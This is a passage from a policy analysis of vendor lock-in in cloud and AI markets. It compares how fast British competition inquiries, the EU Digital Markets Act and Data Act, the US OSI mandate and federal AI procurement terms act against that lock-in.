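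The results support part of this criticism. The CMA found no material progress on Microsoft's practice of charging AWS and Google much more for some of its software than it charges customers of its own cloud. This practice gives Microsoft an advantage over its competitors, so the company had less reason to end it voluntarily. The CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

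Both the EU and Britain began with switching fees, which are easier to define and forbid than technical barriers, although customers had told the CMA that technical work was the greater obstacle. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the end of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products. The CMA began asking developers about access systems and Kubernetes only in November 2026, more than four years after Ofcom began its study, with answers due by 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

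The CMA has kept open the possibility of a full investigation into cloud services, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). That threat gives AWS and Microsoft a reason to keep their promises, but it weakens each time the CMA decides not to investigate.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU can move faster where it already has the power to act. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect many businesses with their customers. On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, the first cloud services covered by the law. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

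The Commission opened its investigations on 18 November 2025, gave the companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, and designated them less than 13 months after the investigations began. The time from opening the investigations to the compliance deadline is about 19 months, a third of the time between the Data Act's proposal and its ban on switching charges.

However, the DMA had applied since May 2023, two and a half years before the Commission opened the case. A company normally comes under it after reaching set thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud providers avoided this because they sell mostly to businesses under large contracts, which makes individual users hard to count, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. The Commission therefore had to use a slower procedure that considers other evidence, including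 switching costs.

The quick designation may also have only a limited effect. The DMA requires gatekeepers to let users move their data continuously and in real time, and forbids them from restricting users' ability to switch between software accessed through their services. According to Kirkwood, few of its other duties were written with cloud computing in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the DMA can deal with the cloud market's problems, and expects to report by May 2027, a month before AWS and Azure have to comply. It may conclude that the law needs new duties, and adding them would take more time.

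### The OSI mandate

The strongest historical warning against acting early comes from computer networks. In the 1970s and 1980s, manufacturers such as IBM and Digital sold networks that used their own protocols, which tied customers to the maker. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols for connecting computers from any manufacturer.

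The US government adopted OSI so that its agencies would not depend on single suppliers. It published the requirement in August 1988, and from August 1990 agencies buying new networks had to ask for OSI protocols. But the ARPANET had been using a competing set of open protocols, TCP/IP, since 1983. TCP/IP also came with a version of the Unix operating system that was popular at universities, and engineers were improving it through daily use. OSI products arrived late and were often expensive.

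Agencies could get exemptions or buy other protocols alongside OSI. Many bought equipment that met the OSI requirement and then ran TCP/IP on it. In 1995 the government dropped the requirement, and TCP/IP became the basis of the internet.

The government was right that agencies needed open protocols but wrong about which ones would succeed. In the timing calculation, *q* represents this risk. David, the economic historian who wrote about QWERTY, had warned in the 1980s that governments can be "blind giants" in contests between technologies, with the most influence when they know the least.

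The case is weaker as an argument against all early action, because the Defense Department had ordered the ARPANET's change to TCP/IP, so a government mandate also helped the winner. The important difference is that TCP/IP was already running on real networks when the department required it. A rule that required a result, such as two manufacturers' computers exchanging files, would have let agencies choose TCP/IP. Because the government allowed exceptions, agencies could use the better protocol years before the mandate ended.

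Governments could easily have made a similar mistake with AI. A government that required its agencies to use the Model Context Protocol in December 2024, a month after its release, would have mandated a version that did not yet have standard authorisation checks. A duty to document every connection and let customers export their settings would not have depended on that version.

### Procurement terms and introductory prices

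A public buyer can ask for safeguards against lock-in when it next signs a contract, without waiting for a law. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to protect themselves against dependence on a single AI vendor. Its recommended safeguards include portable data and models, clear licences and prices, and a duty on the vendor to pass on the knowledge needed to run the system. The rules took effect for new requests for bids about six months later, roughly a tenth of the time the EU Data Act took.

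The memorandum leaves much of the detail to the people who write each contract. "Data portability" could mean a complete, labelled record of every task an AI agent has performed, or a file that no other system can read. Our hospital could make the term more precise by listing what it would need to take with it (prompts, fine-tuning examples, the agent's memory, permissions and test results), setting a format and a deadline for each, and testing the export once a year.

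Soon after the memorandum, AI companies began offering their products to federal agencies for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each charge an agency $1 for a year's use. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months.

An agency that reaches renewal without an agreed price has to bargain when its staff already rely on the product. OpenAI's initial year ran until August 2026, and xAI's offer runs until March 2027. GSA ended Anthropic's offer in February 2026, about six months after it began, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so the agencies lost access before renewal.

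A near-free first year can still be a good deal. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users and the normal price is $30 per user per month, or $3.6 million a year. It pays almost nothing in the first year, then stays for four more years at a price above a competitor's. At a 5% discount rate, the agency loses overall only if the later price is more than about 28% above the competitor's. The later premium therefore matters more than the first-year discount, and the agency can limit it by agreeing on a maximum renewal price before accepting the offer.

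Near-free offers are also less likely to lock an agency in when several vendors make them at once. An agency that pays $1 for ChatGPT and 47 cents for Gemini can test both on its own work and will know at renewal whether it could manage with only one. However, the agency still has to approve each product and train its staff, which costs more than the licences.

Procurement can also strengthen lock-in. Kirkwood notes that Britain's Crown Commercial Service has a five-year agreement with Microsoft for discounted access to its office software, the Azure cloud and its AI assistant, Copilot. Buying these together may save money, but it gives public bodies a reason to choose Microsoft for their next AI product before comparing it with others. The largest buyers have to be especially careful because, in Arthur's model, one big order can decide which technology wins.

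### Comparing the tools by speed

| Tool | Example | Time taken | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | US memorandum on AI purchasing | About 6 months, then whenever an agency signs a contract | Customers whose contracts include the terms |
| Voluntary interface standard | Model Context Protocol | OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year | Users of products that support it |
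| Mandatory interface standard | OSI for US agencies | 2 years from publication to compulsory use, dropped after about 5 more | Agencies, if the standard succeeds |
| Competition remedy under an existing law | DMA duties for AWS and Azure | About 19 months from opening the case to compliance | EU users of the two services |
| Competition inquiry ending in voluntary commitments | British cloud inquiry | 42 months | British customers of AWS and Microsoft |
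| Portability duty under a new law | EU Data Act | 59 months to the ban on switching charges | Cloud customers across the EU |

These times cover different parts of the process. The 19 months for the DMA exclude the years it took to pass the law, while the 42 months for Britain include Ofcom's study. The procurement figure excludes the time agencies take to negotiate and enforce the terms.

Procurement terms are the fastest tool because the buyer needs only one supplier's agreement, but they depend on bargaining power. A health ministry that buys for 200 hospitals can insist on an annual export test. A small hospital probably has to accept the provider's standard contract, so portability laws are useful even though they are slow. In the meantime, a large buyer can help smaller ones by publishing its terms and letting them join its contracts.

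Laws aimed at a particular market leader are poorly suited to AI models because the leader can change before the law takes full effect. If the EU had proposed such a law when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and followed the Data Act's timetable, the law would have taken full effect in October 2027. Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's business customers 18 months before that, in April 2026. Even the Pentagon's seven-month move away from Claude was much quicker than any of the new laws or inquiries in the table.

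A general duty to let customers switch suppliers would still apply after the market leader changed. Its wording has to be broad enough to cover products that nobody sells yet, but broad wording can make it hard to tell which products are covered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that it remains unclear which online services count as "data processing services" under the EU Data Act, a question that neither the Commission nor the member states have settled in the proposed amendments. Until a court or regulator settles it, some suppliers can argue that the Act's switching rules don't apply to them.
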